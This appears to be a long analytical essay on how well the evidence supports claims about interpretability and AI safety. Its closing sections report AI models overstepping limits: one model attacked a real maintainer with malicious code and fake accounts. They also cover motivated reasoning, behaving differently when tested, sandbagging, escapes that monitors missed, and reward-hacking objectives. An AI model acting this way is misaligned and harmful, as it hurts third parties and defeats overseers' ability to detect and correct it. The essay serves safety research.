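Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the negative results come from testing autoencoders on the wrong kind of task. Detecting harmful requests starts from a known concept, which simple methods handle well. Autoencoders are better suited to discovering concepts nobody has specified, such as what makes people click on a news headline. This is a good defence of the tool, because researchers can test the concepts an autoencoder suggests on new headlines. But a suggestion can be right even if the feature behind it plays no part in how the model works, so this success doesn't show that autoencoders find a model's own concepts.

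Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied to the Google DeepMind team with a different objection. He thinks even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not make probes work better on unfamiliar data, so the probes' failure is weak evidence about the list. A member of the team answered that the failure still suggests the autoencoders had missed the right concept. Marks's objection to the probe evidence is reasonable, but the tests with known answers and the repeated runs assess the list directly. Marks accepts that anyone who hoped for an exhaustive and accurate list should now be less optimistic, though he thinks even vague interpretability could be useful.

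The best-known success is steering, in which researchers turn a feature up or down and watch how the output changes. Amodei describes how, after Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Steering is better evidence than a label because it shows that the feature can affect what the model writes. It does not show that the model normally uses the feature that way, since the researchers had pushed it far beyond its usual strength. Peng and colleagues also cite a large comparison of ways to change a model's behaviour, in which asking the model to mention a concept worked better than steering with autoencoder features.

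Audits are a fairer test of whether features help people find something they don't already know. In an Anthropic experiment, one team gave a model a hidden flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. Marks, who worked on the experiment, later acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning had also worked well, so the task seemed easier than he had thought. The audit is still good evidence that interpretability tools can help, but because it involved a single planted flaw, it provides little evidence of how often they would miss one that arose by itself.

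### Which warning signs these claims show

The clearest warning sign is that people treat practical success as proof. Successful steering or editing may not mean that researchers have found the model's concepts, since features kept near random directions did just as well on the editing benchmark. People have also applied results beyond the conditions tested. Bricken's reassuring control covered only one-layer models, and a label that is accurate in English can fail in French.

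Some of the wording also goes too far. Amodei wrote that a year earlier nobody could "identify millions of concepts" inside a network and that "today we can". Paulo and Belrose suggest calling the features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, which is closer to what the evidence supports.

Two other signs of premature closure were present when laboratories first applied autoencoders to commercial models in 2024, but have since weakened. Researchers had tested the method on artificial data with known answers, but typically with only about twice as many features as dimensions, which is a much easier problem than the real one. No one had published a random-network control on language models as large as those Heap and colleagues later used. Both tests now exist, but researchers don't yet have to pass them before announcing a new feature.

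Defenders have mostly avoided using untested assumptions to explain away the method's problems. For example, features might be unstable because different runs divide up the same region differently, and Gerasimov and colleagues tested that explanation by comparing the regions. Rival methods also remain in use, and ordinary probes, still the standard alternative, often perform better.

Interpretability researchers found nearly all of these problems themselves. The Google DeepMind team had trained and released a large collection of autoencoders before it published its negative results. Heap and colleagues published their control less than two years after Bricken's paper, whereas doctors left Palmer's finding largely unchecked for a quarter of a century. For now, the evidence can support the claims that a feature is active on certain texts and that changing it has a certain effect. To call a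 feature the model's concept of deception, researchers would have to show that it is also active when the model itself deceives someone, in any language, and that the deception depends on it.

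## Claims to have explained how a model computes its answers

To show that a model's deception depends on a certain feature, researchers have to trace how the model gets from its input to its answer. If they have the model's weights, they can read or change any single number in it and rerun the same input as often as necessary. None of the scientists in the historical cases had this advantage. Palmer saw only what his suction tube brought up and his stain revealed, and Michelson could not switch off the ether wind to see what changed.

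If someone proposes a mechanism, anyone with the model's weights can remove the parts involved and check whether the output changes as predicted. This is the best reason to think that AI research will avoid the older mistakes, because a wrong account should not last for decades the way the belief that the stomach is sterile did. But the argument assumes that researchers can get from complete data to a correct explanation, and two scientists tested that assumption on a machine whose workings they already knew.

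### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, accurately enough for a simulation to run video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, the way a neuroscientist would treat three behaviours of an animal. They knew that a good explanation would describe how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and moves numbers between small stores called registers and a unit that does arithmetic.

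"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes damaging a chip's transistors one at a time and checking whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three video games. Damage to 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, damage to 1,565 made no difference, and damage to another 186 stopped just one game. Those 186 transistors perform simple functions, such as adding binary digits, that are not specific to any game, but a naive researcher might conclude from this test that some of them are Donkey Kong transistors.

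Other methods also found real patterns without explaining the chip. A few transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though none directly controlled that brightness. A search for patterns across all the transistors found the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, but did not show how the chip carries out an instruction. A method for inferring influence between regions found some true connections and missed others.

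So complete access is not enough, but the study does not show that it is useless, since the same access had allowed the enthusiasts to build a working simulation. Jonas and Kording described their use of the methods as naive. A game uses many parts of a chip at once, and they thought that damaging transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. AI researchers can arrange this by training a network to do only one kind of sum.

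### The clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a small transformer, the type of network behind most large language models. They trained it to do modular addition, which here meant adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and giving the remainder after division by 113. They showed it 30 per cent of the possible pairs, which it first memorised. Only after about 10,000 rounds of training could it add pairs it had never seen, so by then it had learned something general.

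Nanda and colleagues worked out the following procedure from the weights and activations. Let wₖ be 2πk/113 for some whole number k.

1. The network turns a into cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), which give the position of a hand at angle wₖa on a dial. It does the same with b.
2. It adds the two angles, using the rule cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb) and a similar rule for the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
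4. It adds up the scores for several values of k and picks the c with the highest total.

One dial would be unreliable, because the closest wrong answer on it scores 0.998. The network used five dials, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong answer that scores high on one dial usually scores low on another.

This account describes a circuit, a subset of a network's components said to carry out a particular computation. Nanda and colleagues tested the account with interventions, removing or replacing part of the network's activations to see how its output changed. When they replaced the activations of 433 of the network's 512 hidden units with values from their formulas, the network's error rose by only 3 per cent. Removing any one of the five dials from the final scores seriously worsened the network's performance. Removing everything except the five dials reduced the error by 70 per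 cent, as if the rest had been noise.

These are good tests, and the account could have failed them. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they "fully reverse engineer the algorithm learned by these networks".

### The pizza

Within months, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that similar networks can add in another way. They trained two kinds of transformer on sums modulo 59, one standard and one with fixed attention. Attention controls how much each position in the input contributes, and they fixed it so that both numbers always counted equally. Both networks learned to add perfectly and arranged the numbers in circles.

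The clock method requires multiplication, which a network with fixed attention cannot easily do. According to Zhong and colleagues, such a network instead finds the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the pairs 11 and 1, 10 and 2, and 8 and 4 each add up to 12, and their midpoints lie on the vertical line through 12 and 6. Pairs that add up to 6, such as 1 and 5, have midpoints on the horizontal line through 3 and 9. The network can therefore determine the answer from the line the midpoint falls on. Zhong and colleagues called this the pizza algorithm because the lines divide the circle into slices.

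The method fails when the two numbers are directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is the centre of the clock face, but so is the midpoint of 10 and 4, although the sums differ. This weakness provides a discriminating test. The two algorithms give an answer c the scores

clock: cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(wₖ(a − b)/2)| cos(wₖ(a + b − c)).

In a clock network, the score of the correct answer does not depend on how far apart a and b are, whereas in a pizza network it shrinks to almost nothing as they approach opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for 75 per cent. If they had tested only the clock formula, 75 per cent might have looked like a good enough fit to accept the wrong explanation.

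Some of the interventions on the original network would not have distinguished the two algorithms. A pizza network's scores also contain the clock terms, and removing everything else would probably improve its performance too, because that removes its weakness on opposite numbers. The fit of the clock formula is better evidence. The formula can account for only about 80 per cent of the variation in a pure pizza network's scores, but it accounted for 95 per cent in Nanda and colleagues' network. Their account of that network therefore held up well against the pizza alternative, but it does not apply to all networks that learn the same task.

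Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention gradually and saw networks switch from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, with possible hybrids in between. Only 34 per cent of their one-layer networks, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers neatly enough to count as circles. The researchers left most of the other solutions unexplained.

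### Whether the two algorithms are really one

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza are versions of one more general algorithm rather than different algorithms. In both, a hidden unit responds to a group of answers that lie close together on one dial, and the network combines several such groups until only one answer fits them all. They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a positive whole number below 91 must be 10 if it leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13.

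McCracken and colleagues used their description to predict that the number of dials should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and found that it did in networks of several designs. This test matters because a description this general could become so loose that no result would count against it.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the totals that reach the hidden units in a clock network and a pizza network released by Zhong and colleagues. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in these totals, and the points formed the disc expected of a pizza network. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

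Both groups could be right about their measurements. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at what goes into the hidden units, whereas Zhong and colleagues define the pizza algorithm by the pattern in the final scores, where the two networks did differ. Part of the dispute is about what counts as the same algorithm. Each side has been able to check the other's networks because it had complete access to them, but that access cannot settle which level of description to use.

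### Networks that learn to combine shuffles

A clearer contradiction arose over permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. Shuffling five cards twice amounts to a single reordering, which a network can learn to predict. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the clock idea to this task and others like it. On their account, the network represents each permutation as a matrix (a grid of numbers) and multiplies the matrices.

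Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same set-up for permutations of five and six cards and came to "completely different conclusions". They found units that help check whether a particular card ends up in a particular position. Each unit's input is the sum of two numbers. One depends on where the first shuffle puts the card, and the other on the place from which the second shuffle would move a card to the position being checked. If the places match, the two numbers cancel. A partner unit with the signs reversed responds to mismatches that the first does not, so both output zero only if the card has reached that position. With five cards, checking all 25 combinations of card and position is enough to identify the whole permutation.

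Stander and colleagues tested their account with interventions, and McCracken and colleagues regard it as refuting the general matrix theory. But in 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues found structure that both accounts had missed. They also set a stricter test, which was to turn an explanation into a mathematical proof that the network gets most answers right. Of the three accounts, only theirs led to a useful guarantee, and it guaranteed high accuracy for fewer than half of the networks they trained.

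The choice of analytical tool can also mislead. Earlier work had suggested that networks multiply numbers in a more complicated way than they add them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent complexity to analysing multiplication with a transform suited to addition, and reports that the right transform reveals a network converting multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5. Palmer's stain hid bacteria in a similar way, although here the researchers had all the numbers and arranged them badly.

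### When several explanations pass the same tests

An explanation is identifiable if no other fits the available evidence equally well. No experiment could decide between Lorentz's and Einstein's theories, for example, so neither was identifiable. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the simpler example of a magnetised iron filing, which looks and weighs the same as an ordinary one but can be told apart with a magnet.

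Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on text in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A unit that makes the model choose masculine words might respond to doctors or to men. If it responds to doctors, the model is biased, but if it responds to men, the model may be getting the grammar right. No amount of similar text can show which is true, so researchers would need sentences about female doctors or men with other jobs.

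In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues measured how serious the problem is in networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. The networks had learned simple logical functions like exclusive-or, which can be computed in different ways, such as "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Many explanations met the field's own standards. Different circuits in one network reproduced its behaviour, a single circuit had several valid readings, and several incompatible algorithms matched the same network. Missing data cannot be the reason so many explanations passed, because the researchers had searched the networks completely.

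The same year, Denis Sutter and colleagues found a different problem with causal abstraction. In this method, researchers propose an algorithm and match each of its steps to part of the network's activations. They then transplant those activations from one input to another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the rule for translating activations into steps can be. They even got perfect scores on this test with language models that had random weights and could not do the task. A sufficiently complicated translation rule can itself perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

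Interventions have a related weakness. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that replacing activations can produce the expected change in output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. The intervention creates the effect in such cases, but the result can be mistaken for confirmation of the proposed mechanism.

### Ways to narrow the choice

One reply is to demand stricter tests, and Joshi and colleagues recommend testing whether a circuit is necessary as well as sufficient. If restoring its activations brings a behaviour back, the circuit is sufficient under those conditions, but another circuit might also restore it. Researchers should also check whether removing the circuit destroys the behaviour, and repeat both tests on unfamiliar inputs. More varied tests rule out more explanations, but they cannot distinguish between two that predict the same result for every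 possible intervention.

Researchers can also limit which explanations they will accept. Sutter and colleagues' result depends on allowing very complicated translation rules, but most work on causal abstraction allows only simple linear ones. That restriction rules out the trivial matches, but the conclusion then depends on whether the network stores information linearly. Joshi and colleagues point to mathematical results that guarantee a unique answer, up to the order and scale of the concepts, if the data vary in the right ways. The guarantee doesn't cover concepts that always change together in the data, as sentiment and topic might.

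A third approach is to test the methods on networks with a planted algorithm, where the researchers already know the answer. Jonas and Kording had recommended this for neuroscience, with the microprocessor as a test case. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Tracr, a program that converts short pieces of code directly into the weights of a transformer. Its networks don't resemble trained ones, so in 2024 Rohan Gupta and colleagues trained networks to follow a chosen circuit. If a method fails to find a planted algorithm, that is strong evidence against it. Finding one is weaker evidence for it, because people tend to plant tidy algorithms and training may produce messier ones.

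Méloux and colleagues also raise the possibility that explanations need not be unique. Engineers can use two different descriptions of the same circuit if both correctly predict what happens when they change it. Relying on either one is reasonable for many purposes, including repairing a known fault. It is riskier when predicting what a model will do in new conditions, where explanations that have agreed on every test so far may disagree.

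### How strongly researchers word their claims

Joshi and colleagues also examined whether the wording of interpretability papers matches the evidence. They coded 186 claims from 50 papers on a three-level scale. The lowest level covers claims that activations and behaviour are correlated, and the middle level covers claims that changing the activations changes the behaviour. The highest level covers claims about what would have happened in a particular case, or about *the* mechanism. Joshi and colleagues placed words such as "encodes" and "computes" at the highest level.

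By this standard, 53.5 per cent of the claims were worded more strongly than their methods could support. Most of these were one level too strong, for example calling a set of components "the circuit" when an intervention had shown only that changing them affects the output. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers, so lack of space does not explain the overstatement.

The figure is quite uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, did the main coding with human oversight. When the same model coded the claims again in an automated run, the share fell to 41.9 per cent. Seven models that coded the same claims gave figures from 34 to 66 per cent and agreed only moderately on how strong the wording was. The coders also treated "may encode" as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the result as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. They coded one unnamed paper's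 claim of "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm as too strong, although several groups had replicated its findings.

In a second audit, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (May 2026), Lin and Liu looked for identification assumptions. These are the conditions that must hold for the evidence to support the claimed cause, for example that an intervention does not activate a normally idle pathway. They found no section devoted to such assumptions in any of ten papers, then extended the audit to 30 papers and again found none. In 19 to 26 of the 30, depending on the coding rule, they judged that the researchers had treated a successful test score as if it established the cause.

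The larger audit is weaker than it sounds because its coders read only abstracts and basic details, which can't show whether a paper has a section on its assumptions. Lin and Liu did search the main text of the ten papers, and found that six discussed some assumptions without giving them a section. The two coders of the larger sample also often disagreed, especially about what counts as stating an assumption. Together, the audits make it likely that overstatement is common, but neither gives a reliable rate.

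### The warning signs in this work

Exaggerated wording is the clearest of the seven signs. *The Discrete-Log Clock* still described modular addition as "fully reverse-engineered" in June 2026, after three years of argument over what the networks do. Researchers have also extended results beyond the cases they tested, for example by turning the clock idea into a general theory of how networks learn group operations.

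Two other signs were present at first for modular addition but have since weakened. Nanda and colleagues had not tested the clock algorithm against the pizza algorithm because nobody had yet described the pizza, which is the situation Stanford warns about. Zhong and colleagues later described the pizza and tested it against the clock in the same paper. Researchers can now also check their methods on planted algorithms, which was hard to do before 2023, but they don't have to do so before publishing an account of a circuit.

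People still sometimes treat a successful intervention as proof of a mechanism, although Méloux and colleagues showed that incompatible mechanisms can pass the same tests. But there is little sign that researchers are dropping rival explanations without refuting them, since new accounts of modular addition keep appearing. Defenders of these accounts haven't relied mainly on untested revisions either. McCracken and colleagues, for example, tried to reconcile the clock and pizza accounts, then checked a prediction that followed from their attempt.

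Full access has therefore helped researchers find errors faster. Stander and colleagues published their challenge to the matrix theory within a year. But modular addition is one of the field's standard test cases, and several groups have studied it in networks with only a few layers. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more circuits to solve much harder tasks. An explanation of a circuit in a large language model deserves less confidence if only one group has examined it and nobody has tried to develop a rival explanation.

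## Claims that a model is safe

Nobody can yet explain the circuits of a large language model well enough to predict its behavior, so developers judge its safety mainly by testing it. They also read its written reasoning and sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from it. A good result covers only the cases they tested, but a safe model must also behave safely in situations that haven't come up yet.

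A model's failures are easier to establish than its safety. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, describes leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Alignment roughly means that a model reliably acts as people intend and respects the limits they set. To test it, researchers have to find out whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, calls this "a significantly harder scientific problem" than measuring what a model can do.

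### What a run of passed tests shows

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that n independent tests all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were any higher, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty. But people may use a popular model 100 million times, and a model that failed 3 times in 10,000 would then fail about 30,000 times.

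| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The true rate could be far below the limit, or zero. Testers can also learn more from each test by choosing situations where they expect trouble. But the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, and that assumption is usually the weakest part of the argument.

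Suppose a model misbehaves in 80 per cent of situations of a certain kind, and only one use in 100,000 is of that kind. Then 10,000 tests drawn at random from real use would have a more than 90 per cent chance of revealing no failure. Yet 100 million uses would include about 1,000 of these situations, and the model would misbehave in about 800 of them. If the testers wrote the tests themselves and never thought of this kind of situation, they could run any number of tests without finding these failures.

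In 2026 Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems. It found seven runs, or about one in 70 million. But only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed signs of internet access, and all seven runs came from security exercises that wrongly told the model it was offline. When Anthropic built a similar exercise, Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 80 per cent of runs.

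### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better in a test than elsewhere because it recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that in about 13 per cent of its conversations with an automated auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked that it might be being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, running more tests of the same kind will not expose the problem, just as more biopsies with the same stain would not have corrected Palmer's result.

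To measure how much this mattered, Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns in the model's activations that seemed to represent a situation as artificial. They had found some of these patterns with sparse autoencoders. Misbehaviour increased in some tests, but they judged that the model still generally behaved better than its predecessors. This was the right kind of experiment because it changed the suspected cause directly, but its result is only as reliable as the evidence that those patterns represent what the researchers think they do.

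Counting how often a model mentions that it might be in a test can also understate the problem. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned this less often than Sonnet 4.5, but both models could tell tests from real use when asked to.

### The incident of July 2026

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 before releasing it in June 2026 and found its behaviour roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its published assessment, changing its description of misalignment risk from "low" to "very low".

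On 28 July UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems during a routine test of models' hacking abilities. The models had internet access, and some of their safety filters were off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for most of them, acting outside the limits of the test in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no harm resulted.

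The "very low" rating could still be right if it referred to the chance of a catastrophe. But Anthropic, discussing similar incidents of its own, acknowledges that its tests before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Those tests had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted limits. This is the problem Stanford describes, in which the right possibility is not among those considered.

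During the attack, Mythos 5 wrote that the maintainer was a simulated character. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an honest mistake explained its behaviour by replaying the episode with every response simulated. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. As they added more, the model more often answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task, but it still attacked in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

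So asking the model about the attack would have given a misleading picture of what it would do. Its arguments that the maintainer was simulated were also poor. In one, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although a human who used such assistants would have had the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the attack continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect it arose because training had favoured finishing tasks, though they admit that their evidence for that cause is indirect.

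### Whether newer models misbehave less

Järviniemi and colleagues then put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read the models' reasoning to see why the other attempts had stopped.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
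| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |

Two models scored zero, but GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring because that model mostly gave up when an attack looked too difficult. A more capable model with the same tendencies might go ahead with the attack.

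The large fall among Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 could be due to better alignment. But the newer models also recognised much more often that their alignment was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the fall to better alignment.

Recognising that a scenario is artificial can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89 per cent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated. A model may do things in a scenario it treats as fiction that it would not do to real people, so the 32 per cent figure could be too high. The attacks still went beyond the limits of GPT-6 Astra's task.

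Anthropic has some evidence of improvement. It found that biased reasoning, the tendency to read evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, had generally decreased across its released models. Adding more alignment exercises to a model's training also reduced biased reasoning on tests kept separate from that training. This is better evidence than a falling trend alone, because the researchers changed something and saw the expected effect. In Anthropic's version of the security exercise, the rate of severely harmful actions fell from about 80 per cent for Mythos 5 to about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

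There is no sign that rule-breaking by models is declining across the industry. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports more of these attacks by GPT-6 Astra than by its two predecessors. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that all five models in a separate AISI study broke the rules on security tasks. Three successive OpenAI models cheated in 14.1, 11.4 and 12.6 per cent of runs. With 475 runs per model, chance alone would typically shift each rate by about 1.5 points, so these figures show no clear trend.

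A lower rate of misbehaviour also doesn't guarantee less harm. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, says the company called that model both its best-aligned so far and probably its greatest alignment risk. A more capable model can do more damage when it does misbehave. If failures become half as common but each does three times as much harm, the expected harm rises by half.

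### What written reasoning shows

Most leading models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers can search it for signs of bad intentions. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this opportunity promising but imperfect, and possibly fragile. One argument for it is that a model needs the text as working memory on hard enough problems, much as people need paper for long division, so a complicated plan should leave traces there.

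In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models disclose what influences their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was included, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful account of the model's reasoning would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39 per cent. So if a model's written reasoning leaves something out, that is weak evidence that it did not influence the answer. But a model can follow a hint without writing anything down, so the study does not show that a model could hide a long and difficult plan as easily.

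Newer models need to write down less of their working. AISI tested which mathematics problems models can solve without written working, and rated each problem's difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. GPT-6 Astra could solve 40-minute problems, while the models tested before it could manage only about six minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The more a model can do without writing, the weaker the argument that dangerous plans must appear in its text.

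Monitors that check only a model's actions have also become less reliable. In AISI's least protected simulation, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. Monitors still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

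In May 2026, AISI researchers drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026) to describe how oversight was likely to erode. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties oversight depends on were weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

OpenAI's evidence has moved in the same direction. In March, its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated models' difficulty controlling their written reasoning as reassuring. In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that some kinds of training can increase this control, and that models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI now expects models to become harder to monitor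 through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The March finding may have been correct, but it described the models of that time.

Developers may be able to slow or reverse the trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model for writing reasoning that is informative about its answer. The method helped with all three models tested whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, and also with models whose reasoning nobody had degraded. It is not yet known whether it would work on the largest commercial models.

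Even a full, detailed chain of thought can mislead. When Anthropic first disclosed three of its own incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures. Claude had repeatedly written that its targets were part of a simulation, so it seemed to have attacked real ones because it believed this. Further experiments changed the company's mind. When researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, it admitted more often that someone could be harmed but mostly kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

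The same reasoning would have caused one of Anthropic's automated monitors to fail, because it treated the environment as simulated and so classified the behaviour as causing no real harm. But the company found that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, and that the filters on its public models would have blocked all three incidents.

### Knowledge that seems to be gone

Developers can also use unlearning to try to make a model forget dangerous information, such as how to produce a biological weapon. If the model then fails questions on the subject, the knowledge may be gone from its weights, or it may still be there but no longer used in the model's answers. Poor test results fit both explanations, but if the knowledge is still there, later changes to the model could bring it back into the answers.

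One good test of unlearning is how easily the knowledge can be recovered. If recovering it takes much less training than a model without the knowledge would need, unlearning probably didn't remove it. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger restored 88 per cent of models' original accuracy without supplying the missing facts. In November 2026 researchers in the Anthropic Fellows programme reported that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who relies on unlearning should therefore have to show both that the model no longer produces the information and that the information is hard to recover.

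### Searching for planted faults

Auditing exercises give the best evidence on whether testers would notice a hidden problem, because the organisers know what the problem is. In the 2025 Anthropic audit described earlier, the planted flaw was a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the system that scored the model's answers during training. The three teams that found it could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth team, which failed, could only converse with the model. Four teams are too few to give a useful success rate, since three successes out of four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent.

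Later that year Anthropic gave the same task to an automated investigator built from a language model. Working alone, it identified the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42 per cent. An investigator that can repeat an audit many times could be very useful even at these rates, provided someone can tell its correct findings from its mistakes.

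Some hidden faults are harder to find. In December 2025 UK AISI reported on an exercise about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify the sandbaggers. The exercise covered ten detection methods, but the second team could not reliably distinguish the sandbaggers from models that were simply weaker.

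A fault that nobody planted could be easier to find than a planted one, because nobody has tried to hide it, or harder, because it may not be a single, well-defined objective. An audit that finds a planted fault therefore shows that the method can find one kind of problem. If the audit misses the fault, a clean report from the same method is weak evidence that a model is safe.

### How close alignment is to being solved

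Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger both work on alignment at Anthropic and disagree about how hard the rest of the problem will be. In January 2026 Leike argued that alignment was not solved but increasingly looked solvable, citing falling rates of misaligned behaviour in automated audits of successive models. He has also long argued that people need only align models that are good enough at alignment research to help align their successors, rather than work out for themselves how to align machines far more intelligent than humans.

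Hubinger had argued in November 2025 that alignment remains hard and unsolved. He agreed that current models were mostly quite well aligned, but he thought researchers had not yet faced the hard parts. People can still read most of what a model does and judge whether it is good, but this will become harder as models surpass them. A model might also behave well for the wrong reasons, and then behave badly in new conditions. He also worried that training models on long tasks in the real world could favour those that seek power.

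They disagree mainly about how far success with today's models will carry over to later ones. The events of 2026 partly support both sides. Mythos 5 behaved much worse than the model before it, although pre-release tests had rated the two about equal, which supports Hubinger's worry about new conditions. Researchers then reproduced the problem, and later Claude models showed much less of it in tests, as Leike would hope. However, if those models behave better because they recognise tests, the real improvement is smaller than the results suggest.

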